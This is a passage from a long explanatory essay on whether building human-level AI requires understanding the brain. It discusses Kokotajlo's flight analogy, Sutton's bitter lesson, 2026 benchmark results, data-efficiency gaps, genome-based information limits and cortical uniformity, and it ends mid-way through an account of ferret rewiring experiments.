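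Children are the clearest evidence that human behaviour can be learned. They learn it in less than twenty years, from noisy and limited experience. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as arbitrary data, no child could manage it. Children presumably succeed because they are born with suitable learning rules and a suitable brain layout, and because they only have to learn what people actually do. It also helps that they can act, ask questions and see what happens.

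A defender of the theorem could say that evolution did the hard part, and that a newborn's brain is the product of a search over hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals, which no engineer could repeat. But an engineer who studies brains can examine what the search produced without repeating it. She also has an easier target than Dr. Ingenia, who must imitate people. A machine that could learn physics and run a business in ways no human would think of would have human-level intelligence, even if nobody mistook it for a person. It is harder to say how much of evolution's work the engineer would have to recover, and the theorem doesn't help answer that.

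### The claim that brains do not compute

A few scientists reject the assumption, which van Rooij and colleagues grant, that thinking is computation. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians can see the truth of certain statements that no fixed set of formal rules can prove, so their understanding cannot come from a program. He suspects that it depends on undiscovered physics inside neurons. Critics reply that a mathematician can be sure of such a statement only if she knows that the rules never contradict themselves, and that nobody knows this about the rules of their own mind. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who wrote *The Relativistic Brain* (2015) with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel, holds that brains work as continuous, undivided wholes that no digital machine can reproduce. Few neuroscientists or computer scientists accept either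 view. If either were correct, understanding how brains work would not be enough to write a program that works the same way, although engineers might still build a mind out of something other than a digital computer.

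## The case that understanding the brain is unnecessary

Byrnes and critics such as Allen and Greaves disagree about how soon brain science could tell engineers enough to build human-level intelligence. Some AI researchers think both sides overrate the brain's relevance. They think engineers can find their own designs for intelligence, and that the brain's complexity is hardly any evidence of how difficult that will be.

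### Why evolution makes complicated brains

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) makes this argument in reply to people who thought powerful AI must be far away. It is about "transformative AI", which would do work such as running companies or designing new chips. Kokotajlo imagines that such a system needs only a simple neural network, ten times the size of his brain and trained for ten times as long. Even if that were true, he argues, human brains would look just as complicated as they do now.

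A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile and cause trouble at birth, so evolution would favour complex designs that get the same abilities from a smaller one. Learning from ten times as much experience would require a much longer childhood, with more risk from predators, so evolution would build in some behaviour as instinct. Evolution also tests millions of animals over millions of generations anyway, so it needs almost no extra trials to find intricate improvements. And an animal with a capable but blank brain would leave few descendants, because nothing would make it want to reproduce. Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's complexity might exist to give animals the right goals, and contribute little to their abilities. Byrnes holds a similar view of much of the steering subsystem.

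The reasoning is easier to check as a calculation. By the rules of probability, someone who learns that the brain is intricate should update like this:

new odds that AI is hard = old odds × P(intricate brain if AI is hard) / P(intricate brain if AI is easy)

Suppose evolution would produce an intricate brain with probability 0.99 if AI is hard and 0.95 if it is easy. The ratio is 1.04, so learning that the brain is intricate should move someone from 50 per cent confidence that AI is hard to only 51 per cent. Kokotajlo claims that the actual probabilities are this close.

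That seems right for complexity in general, but a particular feature of the brain could still be a serious obstacle. Kokotajlo therefore argues that a sound objection must show both that AI probably needs the feature and that engineers won't work out how to supply it soon after they can train brain-sized networks for a human lifetime. Allen and Greaves's version of the complexity brake shows neither, since they pointed to the variety of neurons without showing that intelligence depends on it.

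### The comparison with flight

Kokotajlo supports the argument by comparing the objections to AI with objections that someone might have made to flying machines in the late 1800s.

| Objection to flying machines | Objection to AI based on neural networks |
|---|---|
| Birds flap their wings, while planned machines have fixed wings and propellers | Brains probably don't learn by the same method as artificial networks |
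| Air moving through and between the feathers might matter | Chemistry inside neurons, or cells other than neurons, might matter |
| Nobody knows how birds soar without flapping, or how they steer | Nobody knows why brains learn from so little data |
| Evolution needed an immense number of generations to produce birds | Evolution needed an immense number of generations to produce people |

An optimist of the time could have replied that an engine's power-to-weight ratio was the important quantity, and that people would fly soon after engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo guessed the importance of this ratio before he had any figures. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected data on historical engines. Their ratios rose over the decades, and the first aeroplanes flew at about the time they reached the ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade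 in which the aeroplane was invented, although who invented it depended on insight and experiment.

The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. Many steam engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. These flaws probably don't reverse the general trend.

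The choice of example is a bigger weakness. Kokotajlo made his guess before he saw the engine data, but he already knew that the optimists about flight had been right. A reader suggested nuclear fusion as an example with the opposite lesson. The sun shows that fusion works, and physicists have known for decades what temperatures and pressures they need, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which may mean that intelligence is harder. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like a wider survey of attempts to build something that nature had already produced.

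The history of flight is also less favourable to brute force than his graph suggests. In October and December 1903, Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a piloted aeroplane with a 52-horsepower engine. Both times it fell into the Potomac River. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with an engine of similar weight that produced about 12 horsepower. They had watched how birds twist their wings to keep their balance, and measured the lift of some 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel because they no longer trusted the published figures.

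Kokotajlo could accept all of this, since he says that insight determined who would succeed. But he also argues that with engines a hundred times more powerful, people would have flown without the Wrights' insights. His example was a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor at each tip, though he later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable. More power makes it easier to find a working design, but his example failed because of stability and control, which the Wrights had regarded as the main unsolved problem.

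The Wrights ignored feathers, but they studied birds and found out what produces lift, which is close to what Byrnes recommends for the brain. Flight is therefore a good example of engineers leaving out biological detail, but it gives less support to the idea that they can ignore biology altogether. Kokotajlo does not claim that they can, and he lists inspiration from biology among the ways engineers might discover whatever they are missing.

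### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against imitating human thought comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claims that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He says researchers keep making the mistake of building in their own knowledge because it helps at first and is satisfying. Eventually progress stalls, and computers become so much cheaper that a simpler method overtakes theirs.

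Many researchers tried to program an understanding of chess into computers, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Computer-vision researchers wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but later abandoned them for neural networks that learn what to look for.

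Sutton concludes that programming a machine to reason the way people believe they reason eventually fails. The chess and speech researchers were writing down what they knew, or what they believed about their own reasoning. People who think neuroscience is irrelevant to AI often rely on Sutton's conclusion, but those researchers weren't copying the brain's learning rules. Sutton says the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that programmers should build in only methods that let a machine discover those contents itself.

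Byrnes would agree, since he wants to copy the brain's learning algorithm and leave the machine to acquire its own knowledge. If neuroscientists discovered a general learning rule in the cortex that improved with more computing power, using it would be consistent with the bitter lesson. But the lesson counts against copying large amounts of innate content, so it is a problem for anyone who thinks a mind needs hundreds of specialised modules.

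Some built-in structure remains even in Sutton's own examples. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which engineers built in because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. This assumption is very general, but a person had to choose it, and a network without it needs more data to learn the same thing.

Sutton also doesn't think today's language models have followed his advice. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people. He calls the use of synthetic data, meaning computer-generated training data, "a big mistake".

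### What AI could do by late 2026

Large language models are the strongest practical evidence that engineers don't need a theory of the brain. They are neural networks, which were partly inspired by early ideas about neurons, but their developers did not need to know how the cortex learns. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text, then train them further on examples and rewards.

By September 2026 these systems were scoring at or near the maximum on several tests designed to be very hard. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with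 the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Changing only the harness, to one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, raised the score to 99.9 per cent. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the test appeared in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent a little over a year later. In between, Epoch corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the gain.

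METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, so nobody can tell from this test how much further the newest models have gone. Many jobs also need a success rate much higher than 50%.

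These results are hard to reconcile with Allen and Greaves's claim that the software for human-level intelligence needs a prior scientific understanding of cognition, because developers have produced a great deal of what people call intelligence without one. But language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, whereas aeroplane builders did not train their machines on records of birds in flight. Developers have given their machines an enormous amount of the learned content of human brains without finding the learning algorithm by which people acquired it. Success at tasks that people have already described in writing is therefore weaker evidence about tasks they have not described.

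### Whether this is human-level intelligence

OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days. But people still set the research priorities, and the company hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

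Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, disputed that Astra is AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first convolutional networks, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Byrnes also says that AGI, as he uses the term, does not exist yet.

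Part of this disagreement is about what "human-level intelligence" means. Machines already have it in many subjects if it means getting high scores on difficult exams. But if it means being able to learn the range of work that people can, then how a machine learns matters too, and this is where today's systems differ most clearly from people. An employee gets better at a job by doing it, whereas telling a language model it did well in a conversation has no effect on its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The article reports that many researchers regard the lack of such continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found that no leading model could learn by changing its weights while in use, though researchers had begun to publish methods for it.

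A model can partly compensate by keeping notes and reading them later. But LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes have a stronger case when they point to how machines learn than to what machines can't yet do, because the list of things machines can't do has been shrinking quickly.

### Learning from little data

In 2021 Kokotajlo used data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples, to illustrate a good objection to his argument. A critic could say that the most important work, such as managing a company or designing new chips, offers too few examples for a machine that learns slowly. By the time the machine had enough experience, its skills would be out of date or its mistakes would have cost too much. The critic could add that researchers had tried for decades to match human data efficiency, and that making networks larger improves it too slowly to close the gap. Kokotajlo thought this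 was a good argument, but he had not checked its claims and suspected that some were false.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion would be 50,000 times the human amount, and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times. Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and even if all 16 years of earlier experience are counted, Waymo and Tesla have used at least a thousand times more data.

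Patel thinks AI has improved mostly because developers have supplied more and better data, including work by hundreds of human experts for each skill. Gu, in *More learning, less data*, agrees that models learn inefficiently, and thinks this is why so much of the work of building them goes into preparing their data. Reinforcement learning, which produced many of the recent gains, is especially inefficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model learning to predict text gets something to learn from at every token, while a model learning from rewards may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens to get the single bit of information that tells it whether its answer was right.

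Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that these comparisons exaggerate the gap because they set an experienced person against a network that starts from nothing. Even in a new video game, people already know, for example, that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, tested how much such knowledge helps. They redrew a simple game so that players could no longer recognise the objects in it, and the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. A language model that has finished its main training can also learn quickly, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

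Some programs now learn certain games from very little play. The Atari 100K test gives a program about two hours of practice on each of 26 old video games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reported better-than-human performance on the test, achieved partly by using larger networks. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns to predict what will happen in a game and plans with those predictions. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games but did very badly on some that require long exploration before any reward.

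Byrnes does not find such results conclusive. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the other 39,999,900 in its own simulation, he would still count all 40 million. The human total already includes imagined practice, because a person who replays a chess game in her head takes in nothing else at the time. This is a fair point about how brains learn, but it matters less to an engineer who has plenty of computing power and few real examples.

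Knoche also counts what children see, and estimates that by the age of 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a leading model contains. Patel and Byrnes both reply that people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same point about deaf and blind people, and doubts another popular explanation, that children learn quickly because they choose what to explore. In theory this could account for the whole gap, but the things children actually choose don't look especially informative. The evidence from blindness is strong, but it shows only that people don't need such an enormous volume of early experience, not that early experience is unimportant.

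### Whether larger networks would close the gap

The brain may also learn from less data because it is so large. It has perhaps 15 or 20 times as many synapses as the largest models are thought to have weights, although developers rarely publish the sizes of their models and nobody knows how many weights a synapse is worth. Patel has a mathematical reply. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the error *L* that a language model makes when it predicts text:

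*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, *A* and *B* are constants, and the fitted values of *α* and *β* are 0.34 and 0.28. For a given computing budget, the lowest error comes when the term for size is *β*/*α*, or about 0.82, times the term for data. If the model then becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total error. The amount of data needed therefore falls by a factor of

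1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Even an infinitely large network would save less than a factor of ten, but the gap in Patel's comparison is a factor of tens of thousands or more. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The calculation is sound for networks like those Hoffmann and colleagues tested, but it measures errors in predicting text. Language models are already better than people at that task, so the formula cannot be used to estimate how much text a person would need to reach the same error. A slightly lower error might also let a model learn new things much faster. The formula does rule out the simplest version of Kokotajlo's hope, in which engineers get human data efficiency just by making the same networks bigger.

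Byrnes proposes a fairer test than comparing totals. A general learning program would get 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then practise driving for 30 hours. He says no known program would then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, the companies building self-driving cars would have had a much easier time.

Knoche accepts that a few ideas are still missing, but he doesn't expect them to look very different from today's methods. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a much larger program similar to EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Such a program would need over a thousand times more memory than a current Tesla carries. He expects most improvements in data efficiency to require more computing power. Byrnes thinks a brain-like program could learn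 on something like a single gaming chip, but nobody has tested this or Knoche's driving prediction.

By Kokotajlo's standard, data efficiency is a better objection than the general complexity of the brain, but it is not yet a sound one. Developers can make very useful systems that learn inefficiently. Patel points out that a company can use an absurd amount of data to teach a model one skill, because the model then uses that skill in billions of conversations. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will still learn less efficiently than they do. If so, inefficient machines might help find a more efficient way of learning. But a machine that could learn any human job would probably need to learn from less data, since some jobs offer few examples and change quickly.

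It is also unclear how soon engineers will find it. Neither the game-playing programs nor the language models have shown that they can learn a wide range of real work from as little experience as a person gets. Yarrow Bouchard, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), claimed that language models had made no progress on data efficiency, but that is too strong, because a trained model can pick up a lot from a few examples in its instructions.

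### What success without brain science would prove

If a company built a machine that everyone agreed had human-level intelligence, and its engineers knew no more about the cortex than anyone does today, Allen and Greaves would be wrong that the software has to wait for an explanation of human cognition. It would also be unnecessary to build from the brain's operating principles.

Even if someone built human-level AI without understanding the brain, a method based on that understanding might also have worked. After aeroplanes had succeeded with fixed wings, engineers built small robots that fly by flapping theirs. Researchers would still not know whether they can find the principles by which brains learn, or whether those principles are enough to build a mind. Fewer people might fund that research for the sake of building AI, unless the existing machine learned so inefficiently that a better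 method was still worth looking for.

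## How much design information a builder must recover

The human genome gives a rough upper limit on how much design information someone would need to build a mind from the brain's operating principles. Evolution can pass on a design for the brain only through DNA and the egg cell that starts to read it, and the capacity of DNA is easy to calculate. Some people conclude that the design must be fairly simple, but critics reply that this misunderstands what a genome does.

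### Why the genome cannot hold a wiring list

DNA is a long chain of base pairs. Each has four possible forms, so it carries two bits of information. The human genome has about three billion base pairs:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 million bytes

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared this capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections one by one. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. Each entry in the list has to identify the neuron at the other end, and picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list therefore needs

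10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times more than the whole genome can hold. Zador puts the gap at a million times or more, which is slightly too high on these figures, but he leaves out the strength of each connection, which would widen it. A more compact list wouldn't help much. If each neuron's partners all came from its 10,000 nearest neighbours, an entry would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be 200,000 times too long.

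So the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain, and rules can be very short. The rule "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, and a rule that builds one useful module can build a million copies of it.

*Lost in translation* makes a similar calculation with only one bit per synapse and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a short rule could build the same enormous grid in every brain. The calculation rules out identical innate wiring only where that wiring is too irregular for short rules to generate.

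The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The genome holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits, and a complete table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which others takes only 302², or about 91,000 bits, so the table would fit about 2,000 times over. This gives some support to Byrnes's claim that a tiny worm might be harder to understand than human intelligence, because every connection in the worm could have evolved as a special case, while the human genome is too small to specify a human brain that way.

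A genome's size sets only an upper limit on how much information about the brain's design it can hold, and that limit is often very loose. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a person, but nobody thinks its brain has a more complicated design.

### Kurzweil's million lines of code

Kurzweil went further and used the genome to estimate the length of a program. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) reported his steps.

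| Step | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|
| Base pairs in the genome | 3 billion |
| Bits | 6 billion |
| Bytes | 800 million |
| Bytes after compression | 50 million |
| The brain's share, about half | 25 million bytes |
| Length as a program | 1 million lines |

Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines of code might be enough. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. His estimate therefore covers the learning algorithm, not what an adult knows.

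The compression step is doubtful. Kurzweil said removing repeated sequences would shrink the genome without losing information, but the repeats have diverged over millions of years, and programs designed to compress DNA shorten the human genome by only about a fifth. His figures also vary. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, an earlier reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, less than half his later figure. A better argument for a number of this size is that comparisons between mammals suggest natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the human genome, which would be 75 million bytes.

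He also allowed 25 bytes for each line of code. Ordinary code is repetitive and often compresses to about a quarter of its size, so 25 million bytes of compressed information would correspond to about four million lines.

These corrections don't change his general conclusion. Even with nothing removed, the genome would come to about 120 million lines at this looser rate, which is less code than large software companies maintain.

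### Myers's objection

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers called the premise that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". By his account, the genome holds molecular tools and the conditions under which cells use them. A brain forms because billions of cells respond to one another and their surroundings, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

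One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a small protein that is common in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But RHEB activates a group of proteins that controls growth, and it inhibits another group. Biologists couldn't infer this from the protein's sequence. They had to change one protein at a time and measure what happened to the rest. Myers predicted that no computer in 2020 would be able to work out everything an unknown protein does from its sequence. He was right, since even AlphaFold predicted only the shapes of proteins.

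Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive a brain from its DNA. He meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that nobody can set a limit on the complexity of a process by measuring the information in the seed that starts it. For example, nobody can tell from the number of transistors in an Intel chip how much information went into Microsoft Word, and a perfect imitation of the chip would not come with any games.

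*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a neurology blog post, mostly sided with Myers. It argued that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment, which includes the body. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to spoken language.

### What a short description guarantees

Information theory has an exact version of the point in dispute. Let *K*ₐ(*x*) be the length of the shortest description from which a machine A can produce *x*. If a computer B can simulate A, then

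*K*ᵦ(*x*) ≤ *K*ₐ(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the program that makes B behave like A. In this case *x* is a brain's innate design, A is a living egg in a womb, and the genome is a description that A can read. Kurzweil's limit is a limit on the first term. Myers was pointing to *c*, the chemistry and cell machinery that do the reading.

Kurzweil is probably right that *c* is not enormous. The laws of chemistry are short, and genes specify most of an egg's machinery, so the genome's 750 million bytes already cover much of that machinery. A short program for growing a brain therefore probably exists, but it would simulate development molecule by molecule, and no computer could run it in a reasonable time.

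A builder wants a program that skips development and runs quickly. That program could be longer than the genome, because a protein folds by itself in a cell, while a programmer may have to write out the effect of that folding. It could also be much shorter, because many genes help keep cells alive, which software doesn't have to do.

The analogy with Microsoft Word is weaker. People write software and load it onto the chip, whereas the nearest equivalent to software in a brain is what a person learns. Kurzweil had already said that his machine would need training. A builder can supply pictures and speech without first working out all the information they contain, but she must find out which kinds of experience the brain needs and when it needs them.

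Myers also pointed out that each pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the cortex, is unique. He said that these differences matter and that the genome does not specify them. This is a serious problem for anyone copying a particular person's brain, but more encouraging for someone building a new mind. Differences that aren't in the genome must come from chance or from the cell's surroundings and experience, and a program can include all of these. Engineers already start artificial neurons with different random weights, because if the neurons in a layer began with identical weights, training would change them all in the same way and they would stay identical.

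Myers was most persuasive about the work involved. Researchers have to learn what the design contains by studying brains, because they can't find the right 25 million bytes by trying every possible file. Knowing the design's length gives them almost no idea how many experiments that will take, and Myers complained that Kurzweil never explained how they would do it. The genome argument counts against the idea that the design is endless, but it doesn't support a date such as 2030.

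### A large network from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and a colleague (2024) used artificial networks to test whether a short genome can encode much innate ability. A large network did each task, and much smaller "genomic" networks generated its weights.

Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, which the researchers compared to the chemical tags on the surface of a real neuron. A genomic network took in the labels of two connected neurons and output the weight between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons filled in a layer of weights. The genomic networks were far too small to memorise each weight, so they had to rely on patterns.

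The large network for handwritten digits had 800 neurons in its middle layer and a total of 636,010 weights and thresholds. The genome had 1,973 numbers, 322 times fewer. The researchers trained the large network briefly on 10,000 images, adjusted the genomic networks to approximate its new weights, rebuilt the large network from their output, and repeated the cycle 500 times. They then tested a rebuilt network before it had any training of its own.

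| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training without a genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its accuracy fell to that level, so its ability depended on which weight went where. They also tested networks on tasks learned from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start. Another network, compressed 4.9-fold, controlled a simulated cheetah that ran nearly as well on its first attempt as it ever would.

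A network can therefore have a lot of innate ability without a wiring list. But the experiment can't show that brains get theirs this way, because each generation's training fed directly back into the genome, as if children inherited what their parents learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. The tasks were also narrow, and the highest compression was still well under a hundredth of what a human brain would need. The researchers calculate that the size of the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, since doubling the neurons adds one binary digit to each label. They don't show that a network that small could produce anything useful.

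The photograph network began further training at a higher level than a random network but, to the researchers' surprise, then improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same level. The digit network was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothing, as if it first had to forget the digits. The compressed version did better when the researchers reused only the first layer of the photograph network to learn house numbers. It reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, while an uncompressed copy took 4.8.

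### What Zador and Byrnes conclude

Zador thinks most of what animals do is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. He expects natural selection to favour such abilities. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, and a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed.

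Zador attributes quick learning mainly to innate wiring rather than to a powerful, undiscovered learning algorithm. On this view, a builder would have to recover the wiring rules, and Zador thinks that only a machine structured much like a brain can match human abilities. He is fairly optimistic about the last stage, going from a mouse's intelligence to a human's, because he knows of no fundamental principle in the human brain that a mouse's brain lacks. An engineer who could build the intelligence of a mouse might therefore be most of the way to building human-level intelligence.

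In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes takes most of an adult's wiring to be learned content, so on his view the builder has much less design information to recover. He can also accept nearly all of Zador's examples, because a spider has no cortex, and in mammals the brainstem and spinal cord could produce many of the abilities present at birth.

The 2024 experiment is a problem for both of them. It shows that the cortex need not start out blank just because the genome is too small to list its connections. But Zador wrote in 2019 that innate wiring lets animals learn very rapidly, and in most of the experiment's tests it gave the network only a head start. He also wrote then that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since surpassed a four-year-old in many of these respects, with a structure not much like a brain's,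 so his claim that a machine must resemble a brain now looks too strong.

The genome could also use its limited space to specify cost functions, which are measures of error that train different parts of the cortex. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, has held since 2016 that evolution probably built many specific cost functions. If so, a builder would have to recover a long list of training signals, even if the cortex itself began with no knowledge.

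Experiments could distinguish between these views. Zador cites monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces the first time they saw them. Researchers could silence the cortex of such an animal and repeat the test. If the preference disappeared, that would suggest that the cortex contains innate knowledge, or at least that the preference depends on the cortex. If the preference remained, some other part of the brain must be able to produce it.

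A harder experiment would repeat the shuffling test on a working model of a newborn animal's cortex. Researchers would map the cortex, run the model, and then shuffle its individual connections while keeping the cell types, learning rules and large-scale layout. Nobody can yet model a mammal's cortex well enough to try this. If the shuffled model learned as well as the original, a builder could set the initial fine wiring at random. If it learned much more slowly, the builder would need to find out which of the lost patterns mattered.

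## Whether the cortex learns by one general method

The genome is too small to list a human brain's connections, but it has room for many different learning rules. Building a mind from the brain's operating principles would be easier if the cortex used only one. Cortical uniformity is the idea that every area of the cortex runs much the same learning procedure. A map published in 2016 divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. If the cortex is uniform, researchers can work out the procedure in whichever area is easiest to study and apply it to the rest, an advantage Nicholas Swindale pointed out in *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990). If it isn't, they need to work out several procedures, and nobody knows how many. *How uniform is the neocortex?*, a forum post, treats uniformity as one of the main unknowns in forecasting when AGI will arrive.

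### Mountcastle's columns

In the 1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down, the neurons along its path responded to the same kind of stimulation on roughly the same patch of the body. When he moved it sideways, the responses often changed abruptly. In 1978 he proposed that the whole cortex consists of repeated vertical units he called minicolumns, each a cord of about a hundred neurons that runs through all the layers. Because different areas look alike under a microscope, he thought they probably process signals in a similar way. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because its inputs come from the eyes.

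The anatomy partly supports him. In 1980, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted the neurons in thin strips running from the top of the cortex to the bottom. They found about 110 per strip in nearly every area they examined, in species from mice to humans. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, where the strips held well over twice as many. But in 2008, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons under a given patch of cortical surface varied about threefold between primate species.

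Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain research, popularized and extended Mountcastle's idea. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, he described the cortex as about 150,000 columns that all run the same algorithm, with each column learning its own model of the world and the columns voting on what the person is looking at or touching. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only that columns have a similar "processing" function, and that "algorithm" is Hawkins's word. The difference matters for building intelligence because two circuits could both filter and combine their inputs but learn by different rules.

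Hawkins accepts that columns vary. In a passage that Byrnes attributes to him, from the forum discussion *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*, he wrote that a common algorithm "doesn't mean there are no variations". His example was the primary visual cortex, which has extra layers in primates. Other mammals see without them, so he regards them as improvements to a shared design. He also said on the podcast that people are not born as blank slates.

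In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes likewise thinks that a researcher who really understood one area of six-layered cortex would be well on the way to understanding all the others. He compares the differences between areas to different settings and training signals for a single program. He points out that the six-layered cortex shades gradually into older kinds with as few as three layers. Two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles, have no series of useful programs between them, but an engineer can shrink part of a neural network gradually, and the network will still learn at every stage.

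### When an area gets a different input

If cortical areas differ mainly in their inputs, changing an area's input should change what it does. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this in ferrets, which are born before their visual pathways have finished growing. In newborn ferrets, the group removed some of the brain areas where nerve fibres from the eye normally end, and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eye.

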